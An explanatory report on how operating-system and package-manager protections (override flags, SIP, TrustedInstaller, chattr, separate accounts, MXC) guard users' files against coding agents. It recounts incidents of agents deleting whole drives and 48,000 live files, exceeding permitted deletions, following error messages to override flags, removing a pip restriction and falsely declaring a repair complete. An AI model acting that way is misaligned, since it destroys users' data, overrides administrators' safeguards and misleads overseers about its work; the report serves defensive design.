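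On Debian, the resulting error message first gives instructions for installing the distribution's own version of the package, then for creating a virtual environment, and lists the override, `--break-system-packages`, only after both. This order helps an agent because either of the first two options would usually let it finish the task without touching the system's Python.

Users can set a similar rule themselves with the environment variable `PIP_REQUIRE_VIRTUALENV`, which makes `pip` refuse to run outside a virtual environment. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) used this variable for Codex. For Claude Code, the study used the harness to block eight command patterns that call `pip`, while allowing other commands that began with `python`. Those rules would have allowed a Python script that started `pip`. The variable would still have applied in that case,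 unless the script removed it.

### Install scripts and "assume yes"

These checks cover which packages the package manager installs or removes, but not the scripts inside them. Debian and Fedora packages can contain scripts that run as root before or after installation. A faulty script can therefore delete any file on the system while the package manager reports a routine installation.

`pip` can run a package's code during installation too, and an agent runs `pip` with the developer's permissions. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) explains this risk and cites `torchtriton`, a malicious package that stole login keys from people who ran a standard installation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. An agent may be an easier target than a person because it tends to follow the installation instructions in a project's documentation without questioning the packages' names or sources.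 In an earlier study that the paper cites, explicit malicious instructions never worked against strong defences, but the same payload hidden in documentation succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts.

Ordinary bugs can do similar damage. AIChief, a news site, reported that faulty update commands in Claude Code changed the permissions of critical system files when users had installed it with administrator rights, and that some machines stopped working. Anthropic's *Common installation issues* gives recovery steps that include starting the computer from a USB drive, and recommends installing to a folder that the user can write to without administrator rights. The model played no part in this failure, and a harness without administrator rights could not have caused it.

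Agents also tend to install packages with `-y`, a flag that answers yes to the package manager's questions, because there may be no one present to answer them. The prompt in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tells the agent it is root and encourages it to run `apt-get install -y`. This is sensible in a disposable test environment, but on Ana's laptop the same command would accept any removal that `apt` treats as ordinary, such as that of a database server that conflicts with the new package.

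Even with `-y`, `apt-get` stops if the operation would remove an essential package. Its `--no-remove` option aborts if the operation would remove any package. Adding this option to every unattended installation would be an easy improvement, and it would have stopped the Pop!_OS removal before any confirmation prompt appeared. Package managers can also simulate an operation, which is a form of dry run.

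### An override meant for people

All of these checks come with a way around them, because administrators occasionally need one.

| Check | Override | Where the override appears | Needs administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` on `/` | `--no-preserve-root` | error message | no |
| `apt-get`, essential packages | `--allow-remove-essential` | manual; error message with `-y` | yes |
| `dnf`, protected packages | `--setopt=protected_packages=` | configuration setting in the manual | yes |
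| `pip`, PEP 668 | `--break-system-packages` | error message | not always |

Labushev (2014), in *Re: recent updates*, shows what GNU's `rm` prints when it refuses. The first line warns that the command is dangerous, and the second begins "use --no-preserve-root to override this failsafe". This is good design for human users, because having to stop, read and type something unusual gives them a chance to realise that they didn't mean to run the command.

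The delay is less useful with a model than with a person, because a model can type a long flag without effort and a script can supply a confirmation phrase as easily as a person can. The refusal does give the model another turn to reconsider, and if it tried to delete `/` by mistake, the error message may be enough for it to notice. But if the model is treating the deletion as part of its task, the same message shows it how to override the refusal.

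When a warning stopped an unattended command in Prisma, a tool for managing databases, older error messages named the flag that would bypass the warning. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that agents follow such messages because they are trying to get the command to finish without an error. Madden blames this pattern for a case in which a request about one database field ended with 87 deleted tables. However, Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma, and a few striking cases can't show how common the behaviour is.

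There seems to be no published figure for how often agents use override flags. The nearest evidence is from *Door's locked try the window*, which found that coding agents often worked around a different kind of refusal, read-only files, instead of stopping. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that exceed their task, counts unrequested package installations as violations, but its definition doesn't separate those that needed an override.

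Zhu, Jacob and colleagues have released a record of about 430,000 tool calls from their own use of Claude Code and Codex. If the record includes the text of the commands, anyone could search it to count roughly how often the flags in the table appear. The useful number, though, would be the share of refusals that an agent overrode, since most commands are never refused.

Training may push agents to remove restrictions they should leave in place. In one task from *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), an agent had to repair `pip`, but a system-wide setting prevented `pip` from looking up packages online. In one run, the agent found and removed the setting, and the repair succeeded. In another, it left the setting in place and wrongly declared the repair complete. Removing the setting was right because the user had asked for a working installer. On a company's computer, however, an administrator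 might have added the same setting on purpose, and an agent couldn't tell the difference from the file alone.

Some harnesses address this through instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the model to fix the underlying problem rather than bypass safety checks with flags such as `--no-verify`, and to get confirmation before removing or downgrading packages. Such instructions are useful, but they rely on the model's judgment.

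### Reserving the override for the user

When Prisma detects that an agent is running its database reset command, it refuses and requires the agent to explain the consequences and ask for the user's explicit consent. After the user agrees, the agent sets a variable named `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again. This is much better than an error that only names a flag, but an agent that misread a remark as consent, or never asked, could still set the variable.

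Protection is stronger when the override requires something the agent lacks, such as the administrator password for `apt` and `dnf`. The harness runs under an ordinary account without passwordless `sudo`. When a task needs an unusual package operation, the harness shows Ana the exact command and the list of affected packages, and she runs the command herself in a separate terminal. The password requirement does not stop an agent that already runs as root.

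If routine installations make this tiresome, a small helper program with administrator rights can handle them. The agent sends the helper a package name, and the helper runs `apt-get install -y --no-remove` with that name. It never adds an override, and if `apt-get` refuses, the helper passes the request to Ana. The helper must accept only plain names of packages from sources she trusts. Otherwise an agent could submit a path to a local package file, whose scripts would run as root, or an `-o` option that changes `apt-get`'s settings.

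The protections in `rm` and `pip` are harder to enforce, because an agent that can run these commands can usually add the override flag too. The harness can still ask the user whenever a command contains `--no-preserve-root` or `--break-system-packages`. Ordinary work rarely needs these flags, so there would be few prompts, and the first flag is easy to match because GNU `rm` accepts it only when spelled in full. But this rule is still a command filter, and it would miss a `pip` override set through an environment variable or a configuration file.

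The approval should cover one specific operation. Madden contrasts Prisma's old `--accept-data-loss` flag, which allowed any data loss the command caused, with a newer one that allows only the deletions listed in the current plan. A harness could apply the same rule to package removals. If Ana approves removing three packages and the list has grown to forty by the time the command runs, the helper should stop and ask her again.

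## Protected system files on macOS and Windows

The checks in `rm` and `apt` help only if the agent uses those commands. macOS and Windows protect their own system files more broadly. They refuse a change no matter which program requests it, and administrator rights alone don't override the refusal. Like ordinary permissions, though, these protections mostly cover files that Ana could reinstall.

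### System Integrity Protection and the sealed volume on macOS

Apple introduced System Integrity Protection (SIP) in OS X El Capitan in 2015. Before then, root could change any file on a Mac. According to Apple's *About System Integrity Protection on your Mac*, SIP covers `/System`, `/usr`, `/bin`, `/sbin`, `/var` and the apps that come with macOS. Only programs that Apple has signed and given a special entitlement, such as its own installers, can change these files. Other software can still write to `/Applications`, `/Library` and `/usr/local`, so an agent with administrator rights could delete most of the apps the user has installed.

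A file's owner can change its ordinary permissions at any time, but Apple's *System Integrity Protection* describes SIP as a mandatory control, which macOS applies to every process, including those with administrator rights. `sudo rm -rf /usr/bin` therefore fails, and so does a Python script that tries to delete the same folder. To turn SIP off, the user has to restart the Mac in recovery mode and enter a command there. An agent in a terminal can't do that on its own, so this override is much safer than a command-line flag that the agent could set itself.

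In macOS 10.15, Apple also moved the system's files to a separate, read-only volume. macOS 11 added a seal, which Apple's *Signed system volume security* explains. The system computes a hash of each file's data, a short number that changes if any byte of the data changes. It then hashes those hashes together, and repeats this up a tree until a single hash, the seal, remains. Altering one byte of any file therefore changes the seal, which then no longer matches the value that Apple signed.

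On a Mac with Apple silicon, the bootloader checks the seal before it starts the kernel. If the check fails, startup stops and the Mac prompts the user to reinstall macOS. macOS also checks data when reading it and withholds anything with the wrong hash. A user can turn the seal off, but only in a lower security mode and with FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, switched off.

Ana's documents are on the separate data volume, which Apple can't seal because it can't know in advance what her files should contain.

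### TrustedInstaller on Windows

Windows uses file ownership to get a similar result. Each file has an owner and a list of what each account may do with it. For core Windows files, only an identity called TrustedInstaller has full access, and the service that installs Windows updates runs under that identity. Microsoft calls this Windows Resource Protection and introduced it with Windows Vista. Other programs that try to replace or delete a protected file receive an "access denied" error. Microsoft's *Supported Resource Replacement Mechanisms* lists the only approved ways to change protected files, all of which are types of Windows updates or upgrades.

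The previous system, in Windows XP, let a program replace a protected file, then detected the change and restored the original from a cache. The newer system prevents the change, though Microsoft's *Protected Resource List* says that Windows still keeps spare copies of the files it needs in order to restart.

According to the same document, the protected file types include `.mdb`, used for databases, and `.pst`, used for Outlook mail, but Windows protects these files only if it installed them itself. Ana's own `.pst` mail archive is therefore not protected.

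Windows' protection is easier to override than Apple's. Infosec Institute's *Windows Resource Protection* explains that an administrator can take ownership of a protected file and then grant themselves access. This takes a couple of extra commands and no restart, so the protection would stop an accident but not an agent with administrator rights that is determined to fix a Windows file.

Both systems block deletion of their protected files by any route, but they cover few of the files that people mind losing. *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleting 15 years of family photos after the user had allowed it to remove only temporary Office files. No system files were involved, and Docker puts the loss at between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

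### The D: drive in November 2025

Google's Antigravity is a programming environment built around an agent. On 27 November 2025, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), it deleted everything on the D: drive of a user known as Tassos M. He was building an app for rating photos and sorting them into folders. He needed to restart its server, which meant clearing a cache, and asked the agent to do it. The agent ran this command:

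`rmdir /s /q d:\`

`rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `d:\` is the top of the drive. The agent had meant to delete a folder within the project. When the user asked whether he had given permission to delete the drive, the agent replied, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that," according to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*. The user had turned on Turbo Mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking.

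Windows Resource Protection did not help because Windows was on a different drive. D: held only the user's files and those of programs he had installed.

The files also skipped the Recycle Bin. In the exchange quoted by Fudzilla, the agent wrongly attributed this to the `/q` flag, and How-To Geek's article, which the AI Incident Database carries, repeated the error. Microsoft's *Rmdir (rd)* says only that `/q` deletes without confirmation. Techlomedia's *Google’s Antigravity AI wiped a full drive* gives a better explanation, that the command ran in a terminal. The Recycle Bin is a feature of the Windows desktop. File Explorer moves deleted files to a hidden folder on the same drive, while `rmdir` deletes files outright, with or without `/q`.

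A harness rule that bans `/q` would add a yes-or-no prompt, which an agent can answer, but it would not make the deleted files recoverable. In this case the hidden Recycle Bin folder was also on D:, so the command would probably have emptied that too.

Recovery largely failed. Techlomedia reports that the agent tried to restore the project on its own, which probably overwrote some of the deleted data. According to Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025), the user had already backed up most of what he lost to another drive, so the damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. Google said it was investigating.

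### The C: drive in July 2026

Eight months later, a user reported a similar loss on Google's developer forum, this time on the drive that held Windows. In *CRITICAL BUG*, the user describes running Antigravity for months to download scientific journals. On 21 July 2026 a download failed, and the user told the agent to delete the working folders it had created in that session and start again. By the agent's own account, it ran this:

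`rmdir /s /q \`

A single backslash means the root directory of the terminal's current drive. The command doesn't contain `C:`, so a filter that looks for `C:\` would let it through.

The agent called this a syntax error, and a quoting mistake is a plausible cause. Many languages write a quotation mark inside quoted text as `\"`, but the Windows command interpreter, `cmd.exe`, does not treat the backslash that way, so a path can be split and leave a lone backslash. Cursor users have reported the same kind of failure. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, one commenter wrote that reading the command before approving it helps only if the reader parses the path exactly as `cmd.exe` does, "which nobody does mid-task".

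The user first wrote that the agent had completely erased Windows, but the agent's message listed only personal folders, such as Desktop, Documents and Downloads. The agent's version is probably closer to what happened, because Windows Resource Protection should have blocked the deletion of core system files. Windows could still have stopped working, since the C: drive also holds settings, drivers and program data that Windows needs and may not protect, and the user did have to reinstall it.

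The accounts of what was lost and who approved it changed too. The first post described decades of unrecoverable files, but a later one said cloud copies had restored most of them. The first post said the agent could run commands automatically, while the later one said it had often asked for permission and the user had got used to clicking "approve". Either way, nobody examined this command before it ran.

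*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a similar case. A user asked Codex to delete unneeded files in a project folder, and it began deleting the C: drive. The user noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared, after about 700 GB had gone. A recursive deletion usually skips a file that it can't remove and continues with the next, as also happened in the October 2025 deletion on Ubuntu.

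### 48,000 files behind 614 junctions

Those commands at least named the wrong place. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files while working in the right folder.

The account comes from a developer's since-deleted Reddit post, which TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported on 25 September. The developer had software for analysing historical stock-options data and wanted Claude Code to repair it without touching the live files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives the fullest version. The first ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror.

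The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that hold no files of their own and point to other folders. A program that opens a junction sees the other folder's contents, usually without detecting the redirection. These junctions pointed to the live files, perhaps to save the space a full copy would use.

According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, the deletion came from a clean-up script that the agent had written. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files it found inside them. It deleted about 55,550 files, but only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 were live. The script deleted almost 470 of these a second, so the developer had no realistic chance of stopping it by hand.

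The deletion also damaged the project's Git history. Git's index, which lists the project's files, survived, but the file contents, which Git stores separately, did not. As a result, Git still listed thousands of files that it could not restore. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. The criticism is fair, but a remote backup would only have repaired the damage afterwards.

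This was a slip in the sense used earlier. The agent understood the task but was wrong about what was in the folder, and it reported the damage itself, telling the developer to stop and read its message. Such mistakes are easy to make in code. Python has separate functions for detecting symbolic links and junctions, and the one for junctions arrived only in version 3.12. A script that checks only for symbolic links will treat a junction as a real folder.

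### Checking where a path really leads

Suppose that the mirror is in `C:\work\mirror`, the live files are in `C:\work\live`, and a harness allows deletions only inside the mirror. The script reaches `C:\work\mirror\prices`, which is a junction to `C:\work\live\prices`, and deletes this file:

`C:\work\mirror\prices\2019.csv`

The path begins with the permitted folder, so a check on the path as written approves the deletion. The file that disappears is `C:\work\live\prices\2019.csv`.

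Resolving a path means following every link in it to find the file's real location. A check on the resolved path would show that it leads to `C:\work\live` and block the deletion. But if the harness resolves only the folder named in a command such as `rmdir /s C:\work\mirror`, it will miss the junctions, because the mirror is a real folder and the junctions are inside it. The harness has to check every file the script deletes, at the moment of deletion.

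A harness that reads commands can't do this because the script decides what to delete while it runs, but the operating system has to resolve each path to find the file. Windows then applies the permissions of the real file and its folder, whatever path the program used. If the agent had run under an account that could read the live folder but not change it, Windows would have refused all 48,218 deletions. Enforcing permissions at the time of deletion also closes a gap in any separate check, since a program could replace a folder with a junction between the check and the deletion.

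If a harness can't use a second account, a simpler safeguard is to search a folder for links that lead outside it before deleting it recursively, and to ask the user if there are any. In this case the search would have found 614. The safe procedure is then to remove each junction first, which leaves the folder it points to intact, and delete the rest afterwards. However, some development tools routinely create junctions, so on certain projects the question would come up often enough for people to stop reading it.

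### Folder permissions on macOS

Some protections cover personal files. Since version 10.15, macOS has asked for the user's consent before an app can read the contents of Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive or an external drive. A recursive deletion has to list a folder's contents before it can delete them, so it fails without consent.

macOS generally attributes a command-line program's requests to the app that started it. If Ana runs an agent in Terminal and the agent opens her Documents folder, the permission prompt names Terminal. Once she agrees, the permission covers whatever she runs there later, including other agents. Many programmers have also given their terminal Full Disk Access, often years before they installed an agent. This broader permission removes these prompts, so these programmers may never see one for the agent.

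That may be why these permissions didn't protect the documents of the Mac user whose home directory Claude Code deleted in December 2025. Or the user may have clicked "Allow" earlier in the session.

Even a fresh, well-understood consent covers the whole folder and allows both reading and deleting, so an agent that needs to read one contract in Documents can then delete all of them. macOS also asks about only a few folders. If Ana keeps her code in `~/shop`, macOS doesn't ask about it.

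macOS records these permissions separately for each app, so Ana can improve her protection for free by installing a second terminal app, refusing it access to her personal folders, and running agents only there. An agent could get around the restriction by having macOS open a script in her usual terminal, so this setup protects against little besides accidents. Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, can impose tighter limits on individual commands.

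### Controlled Folder Access

Controlled Folder Access is a feature of Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Microsoft designed it to protect against ransomware, which encrypts people's files so that attackers can demand payment. It covers Documents, Pictures, Videos, Music and a few other folders, and the user can add more. Only programs classified as trusted by Defender can change files in those folders. The feature is off by default.

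It differs from the macOS permissions in two useful ways. An untrusted program can still read the files, so an agent could study Ana's documents but not alter them. And changing the list of trusted programs requires administrator rights, which the agent shouldn't have.

Defender allows or blocks changes based on which program makes them, even though the danger comes from the command. An agent might delete files through `cmd.exe`, PowerShell, Python or Node.js, and Defender might allow only some of these. If Ana allows Python because one of her own scripts needs to save to Documents, she also allows every Python script the agent writes. Users can check this before relying on the feature by trying to delete a test file from a protected folder through each of those programs, using the same terminal as the agent.

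Windows also passes a terminal's rights to an agent started in it. If Ana opens a terminal with "Run as administrator", everything she starts in it has administrator rights. An agent started there could take ownership of Windows's own files or, unless another setting prevents it, switch off Controlled Folder Access. Agents should run in an ordinary terminal window.

### Separate accounts for agents on Windows 11

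Most of these problems arise because the agent runs under Ana's account. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* introduced separate accounts for agents. Copilot Actions, an agent that operates desktop apps, runs under one of these instead of the user's account. It works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Linux users can get a similar separation by running an agent under an ordinary second account.

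Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the feature as of December 2025, when it was in preview for volunteer testers and off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on. An agent had limited access to the user's profile, but it could ask for access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user could allow access always, decide each time or refuse.

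The separation protects everything else in the profile, such as login keys and application data. But the three options apply to all six folders together, and the access includes writing, so a user who wants help sorting downloads must also let the agent read and change family photos. In the same document, Microsoft says agent privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and a single setting for six folders falls well short of that.

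The agent's account can also use any folder that is open to every signed-in user. Windows normally lets every signed-in user change and delete files on a newly formatted data drive. A separate account might therefore not have protected the files of the user who lost the D: drive, unless someone had first tightened the drive's permissions.

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) are a more precise tool, letting a developer or administrator list the files and network addresses that an agent may use. Windows enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview in June, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) confirmed in October that MXC was generally available on Windows 11. MXC offers light containment around a single process, meant for coding agents among others, and heavier containment that uses a separate session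 and account.

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), says that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." In its example, an agent updating a website can read and write the site's code but can only read the production server's configuration, even if changing it looks like the fastest way to finish. The agent also can't edit the policy that sets these limits. The developer in the junction case needed much the same policy, with write access to the mirror and read-only access to the live files.

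The table applies the Windows protections to the three deletions, assuming that each works as Microsoft describes it.

| Protection | D: drive | C: drive | Junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Resource Protection | no effect | saves Windows files only | no effect |
| Controlled Folder Access, default folders | no effect | may save Documents and Pictures | helps only if the live files were in a listed folder |
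| Agent account with the six folders shared | probably no effect | saves the rest of the profile | depends on the live folder's permissions |
| MXC policy with write access to the task's folder only | loses only the project | loses only the working folders | saves the live files |

Under the policy in the last row, `rmdir /s /q d:\` would still delete the project that the agent was working on, which might be a week of Ana's unsaved work. But the policy limits the loss to a folder that she knew was at risk and could have copied beforehand.

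MXC also works only for harnesses that use it. GitHub's Copilot CLI had adopted the lighter form by June, and OpenAI was working with Microsoft on combining MXC with Codex. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still describes a local agent as running in the user's session, and says that its tool calls "can" run inside containers. If a harness doesn't use containers, or someone has set it to full access, Ana's files are as exposed as before.

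## Immutable files, read-only mounts and separate accounts on Linux

On Linux, Ana can also have the system refuse changes to files she chooses. She can mark files as immutable so that the kernel won't change them, mount a whole disk as read-only, or run the agent under an account that doesn't own her files. Setting up or undoing any of these protections takes administrator rights, so an agent without those rights can't undo them.

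### What the kernel refuses

The `chattr` command can protect a file from damage by marking it immutable or append-only. According to the manual page *chattr(1)*, nobody can delete or rename an immutable file, open it for writing, create another link to it or change most of its metadata, such as its permissions. Programs can add data to the end of an append-only file but can't write to it in any other way. The kernel enforces both attributes, so they restrict a Python script as well as `rm`.

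Only root, or a process with the `CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE` privilege, can set or clear these attributes, so owning the file isn't enough. This is their main advantage over ordinary read-only permissions, which an agent running as Ana can remove with one command. donttouch, a small tool that guards files against coding agents, uses ordinary permissions along with Git hooks and written instructions. Lib.rs' *donttouch* (2026) compares this protection to a "sign and velvet rope" and says that agents can get around it.

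Both attributes also apply to root until someone clears them, according to *FS_IOC_SETFLAGS(2const)*, the manual page for the underlying kernel operation. If Ana or her agent runs `sudo rm -rf` on the wrong folder, the immutable files survive. The error message is only "Operation not permitted" and doesn't mention an override, unlike the messages from `rm` and `pip`.

Programs can still read an immutable file, so an agent could leak a password from one. A program that already had the file open for writing can keep writing to it, so Ana should set the attributes before she starts the agent. Support varies between filesystems. The manual refers readers to the pages for ext4, XFS, Btrfs and F2FS, and an external drive formatted for Windows may not support the attributes. Ana can check whether a drive supports them by setting one on a test file there and trying to delete it.

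### A key, a log and a photo archive

Suppose Ana has a folder, `~/vault`, which contains a login key, a log and a folder of photos. She makes the key immutable with `sudo chattr +i key.pem`, and the log and the photo folder append-only with `sudo chattr +a app.log photos`. She doesn't mark the photos themselves. An agent running as Ana would then get these results:

| Operation | `key.pem` (immutable) | `app.log` (append-only) | `photos/beach.jpg` (unmarked, in an append-only folder) |
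|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | refused | refused | refused |
| Rename | refused | refused | refused |
| Overwrite | refused | refused | allowed |
| Append | refused | allowed | allowed |
| Read | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Linuxize's *chattr Command in Linux* shows how the append-only attribute protects a log. `echo "new entry" >> app.log` adds a line, but the same command with a single `>`, which would normally empty the file first, fails. The attribute therefore prevents a one-character mistake from erasing the log.

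Marking a folder protects only its list of names, so the agent can't delete `beach.jpg` but can still overwrite the whole file. Overwriting was the most common harm in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. The mark also doesn't protect the contents of existing subfolders. If Ana sorts her photos by year, an agent can't remove `photos/2019`, but it can delete everything in it.

The `-R` option applies an attribute to a folder and everything below it. Ana could use it to make each finished year's folder immutable and leave `photos` itself append-only, so that she can still add new years. If `photos` were immutable, the kernel would block new files there too. New files often inherit a folder's attributes, but not always, so she should check their attributes with `lsattr`.

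If the agent ran `rm -rf ~/vault`, the command would delete an unmarked `notes.txt` in that directory but leave the key, the log and `beach.jpg`. The agent could also rename `vault`, because that changes only the list of names in Ana's home directory. The files would be intact, but a program looking for the key at its old path would not find it.

The attributes suit finished files, such as old photos, tax records and a submitted thesis. They cause problems on files still in use. Many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, which fails if the old file is immutable or the folder is append-only. Git replaces files when it switches between versions of a project, so one immutable file can stop the switch partway through. Software updates replace files in a similar way. Making the `.git` directory and its contents immutable would protect a project's history from deletion,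 but it would also prevent new commits.

### Flags that root cannot clear

FreeBSD and OpenBSD, two other Unix systems, have similar markings called file flags. FreeBSD's *CHFLAGS(1)* lists two versions of each protective flag. The file's owner can set and clear the user version, but only root can change the system version. An agent running as Ana could clear a user flag, so only the system flags would serve as a backstop. macOS has these flags too, and the "Locked" box in Finder sets the user version.

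FreeBSD also has an "undeletable" flag, which blocks deletion but still lets people edit the file, so it would suit a thesis in progress. Linux has an attribute with the same name, but it is meant to keep a deleted file's contents for recovery. No filesystem implements it, according to *FS_IOC_SETFLAGS(2const)*, so setting it would give Ana no protection.

The BSD systems can also stop root from clearing system flags. Their kernels run at a numbered security level, or securelevel. At level 1 or above, nobody can remove a system immutable or append-only flag, or write directly to the disk beneath a mounted filesystem, which would get around the flags. FreeBSD's *SECURITY(7)* says that any root process can raise the level but none can lower it, so an administrator has to restart the machine to clear a flag. On OpenBSD, only `init`, the process that starts all the others, can lower the level.

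FreeBSD leaves this protection off by default. OpenBSD turns it on during normal use, according to its *securelevel* manual page, but someone still has to set the flags on files. As with Apple's System Integrity Protection, the need to restart makes the protection harder for an agent to override. The startup files also need flags, because the system runs them before the security level rises. According to FreeBSD's manual, all this makes upgrades much harder.

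isopenbsdsecu.re's *Secure levels*, a critique of the feature, objects that a single flaw in the kernel can undo it and that it doesn't prevent theft of data. It quotes an OpenBSD developer who said in 2018 that securelevels are "not really used much anymore". These are good objections if the threat is a skilled intruder. They matter less for an agent that has root and is about to delete the wrong folder by mistake, and Linux has no general setting that does the same job.

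### Read-only mounts

Mounting a filesystem means attaching it to a directory so that programs can reach its files. If Ana mounts it read-only, the kernel blocks changes to every file on it, including those in subfolders, without her having to mark any of them. This would work well for a photo archive on its own disk. She would make the disk writable to import new photos, preferably with no agent running, and read-only again afterwards.

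Linux can also show one folder at two paths and make only one of them read-only. Brown explains in a patch to the Linux manual that a file is writable only if neither the filesystem nor the mount point is read-only. The restriction applies only to that path, so if Ana makes a read-only view of her photos at `/srv/photos`, an agent running under her account can still delete them through the original folder. The view protects the photos only if something else keeps the agent out of the original folder, as sandboxes such as Bubblewrap do.

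Files on a read-only mount can still be read, as immutable files can. Oliveira's *Running a Bot on Your Computer Without Giving It Access to Personal Files* gives the example of a bot that needs one spreadsheet from a Downloads folder that also holds a bank statement and a tax return. Mounting the folder read-only would stop the bot from changing the files but let it read all three. Oliveira's solution is to copy the spreadsheet into an empty folder and give the bot access only to that folder, which also protects the original if the bot ruins its copy.

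Some Linux distributions mount system directories read-only. On Fedora Atomic Desktops, this covers the root filesystem and `/usr`, which contains most programs, according to Fedora's *Technical Information*. According to the CentOS project, which makes a related distribution, the mount is read-only "to prevent inadvertent corruption". Installing a traditional package creates a new system image, which takes effect after a restart. If an agent made the mistake that removed the desktop on Pop!_OS, the running desktop would keep working, and Ana could normally return to the previous image if the new one was broken.

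Home directories are in `/var/home`, though, which stays writable, so these distributions have the same gap as the sealed volume on a Mac.

### An account for the agent

If Ana creates a second account, `agent`, and runs the harness under it, the kernel can distinguish the agent's deletions from hers, and ordinary permissions start to protect her files.

If the agent had run in its own account, the `rm -rf ~/` of the 2025 home directory deletions would have become `rm -rf /home/agent/`. The agent would have deleted its own settings and any work it kept there, but none of Ana's documents. A command that started from `/` would also have failed to delete her files, as long as other accounts couldn't write to them.

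Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) describes a programmer who has worked this way for months on Debian. The agent's account has its own project folder and database accounts but no `sudo`, so the agent asks the programmer to run any administrator commands it needs. The programmer set the permissions on their own home directory to `0700`, which shuts out every other ordinary account. Ana should check this setting on her machine, since some systems let other accounts read a new user's home directory.

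With that boundary in place, the programmer runs Claude Code without permission prompts. The agent can still make mistakes in its own account, but the programmer no longer has to approve each command to protect everything else.

In 42% of Zhong and colleagues' cases, the harm reached beyond the project, and a separate account could have prevented much of it. It would have done little in the other 58%, because the agent needs write access to its project. As a rough estimate, if harmful slips followed the same pattern and the account stopped every one outside the project, they would fall from one every 20 days to about one every 34. The benefit is probably larger than that, because Git can often restore a project but usually has no copy of files outside it, such as Ana's photographs.

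PyPI's *A⁴U²* presents a free Linux program that creates a separate account for the agent and gives it read-only or write access to chosen folders. The user has to reinstall many developer tools for the agent, because the originals are in the user's home directory. Sharing them would be easier but riskier, since a malicious agent could alter a shared tool and wait for the user to run it.

The agent can create a similar risk by accident. If it writes a test script with a bad deletion command and Ana runs the script from her own account, the command runs with her rights. She should run the project's tests as `agent`.

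### Shared folders and wrong owners

Ana and the agent usually need to work on the same files. ApostropheCMS's *How to be more productive with Claude Code, part 1*, written by the software company's CEO, describes a typical arrangement. Two accounts, `human` and `ai`, belong to a group called `devteam` and share the folder `/srv/workspace`. A setting called setgid makes new files in the folder belong to `devteam` instead of the creator's own group. Another setting, `umask 0007`, lets the group change new files and denies access to everyone else. Only `human` has the login details for GitHub, so a person reviews the code before publishing it.

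The settings don't always apply. The CEO recommends resetting ownership of the whole project after running `npm install`, which installs JavaScript packages and sometimes leaves odd permissions. (The post gives the command as `chmod`, but `chown` is the command that changes ownership.) A file moved into the folder, rather than copied, also normally keeps its old group.

Longshore's *Fixing Claude Code EACCES* describes a worse permissions problem on a machine where two people's accounts both ran Claude Code. One account had created a folder inside the other's home directory, so the second user couldn't write to it and Claude Code wouldn't start. Longshore wrote a script to set up a shared group, but the error continued until an administrator command returned the folder to its proper owner. The tempting quick fix is `chmod 777`, which ends the errors but removes the protection by letting every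 account change the files.

By default, Git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user, because a repository's settings can make Git run programs. In their note on the change, Git's developers call it "obviously incompatible with the concept of shared repositories". Users can list exceptions, but if Ana makes one for a repository that the agent can write to, any program the agent adds to the repository's settings could run with her rights.

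For many projects, Illuminated Computing gives the programmer and the agent separate copies instead of a shared folder, and they exchange changes through Git. This takes an extra step whenever work moves between them, but the programmer's copy survives if the agent wrecks its own. If a large dataset is awkward to copy, Ana can keep it in a folder that she owns and that the agent's group can only read. The agent can then use the data but not delete or overwrite it.

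All of these permissions require Ana to predict what the agent will need. If a task needs another folder, the kernel denies access and the command fails. Zhong and colleagues point out that existing operating system controls can't pause to ask the user. Ana has to change the permissions and have the agent try again, and after enough interruptions she might give it access to everything.

There is little evidence that these methods prevent damage in practice. Several programmers have published setups with separate accounts. One of these, *claude daemon*, was meant to ensure that Claude would never delete the programmer's home directory by accident. But neither Illuminated Computing nor ApostropheCMS reports an accident that the separate account stopped, and nobody seems to have compared accident rates with and without one. Published examples of immutable files used with agents are even harder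 to find. The case for both methods rests mainly on how the kernel works, which the manuals document well.

### When the agent has administrator rights

On Linux, root can clear a file's immutable attribute, make a read-only mount writable and change the owner of any file. If an agent has root access, immutable attributes and read-only mounts still prevent most accidental changes, but they don't stop an agent that deliberately removes them.

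An agent can also get these rights by accident. After a user enters a password, `sudo` normally doesn't require it again for several minutes. If Ana marks her files immutable and then starts the agent in the same terminal, the agent may be able to use `sudo` without a password during that time. Running `sudo -k` before starting the agent makes `sudo` require the password again.

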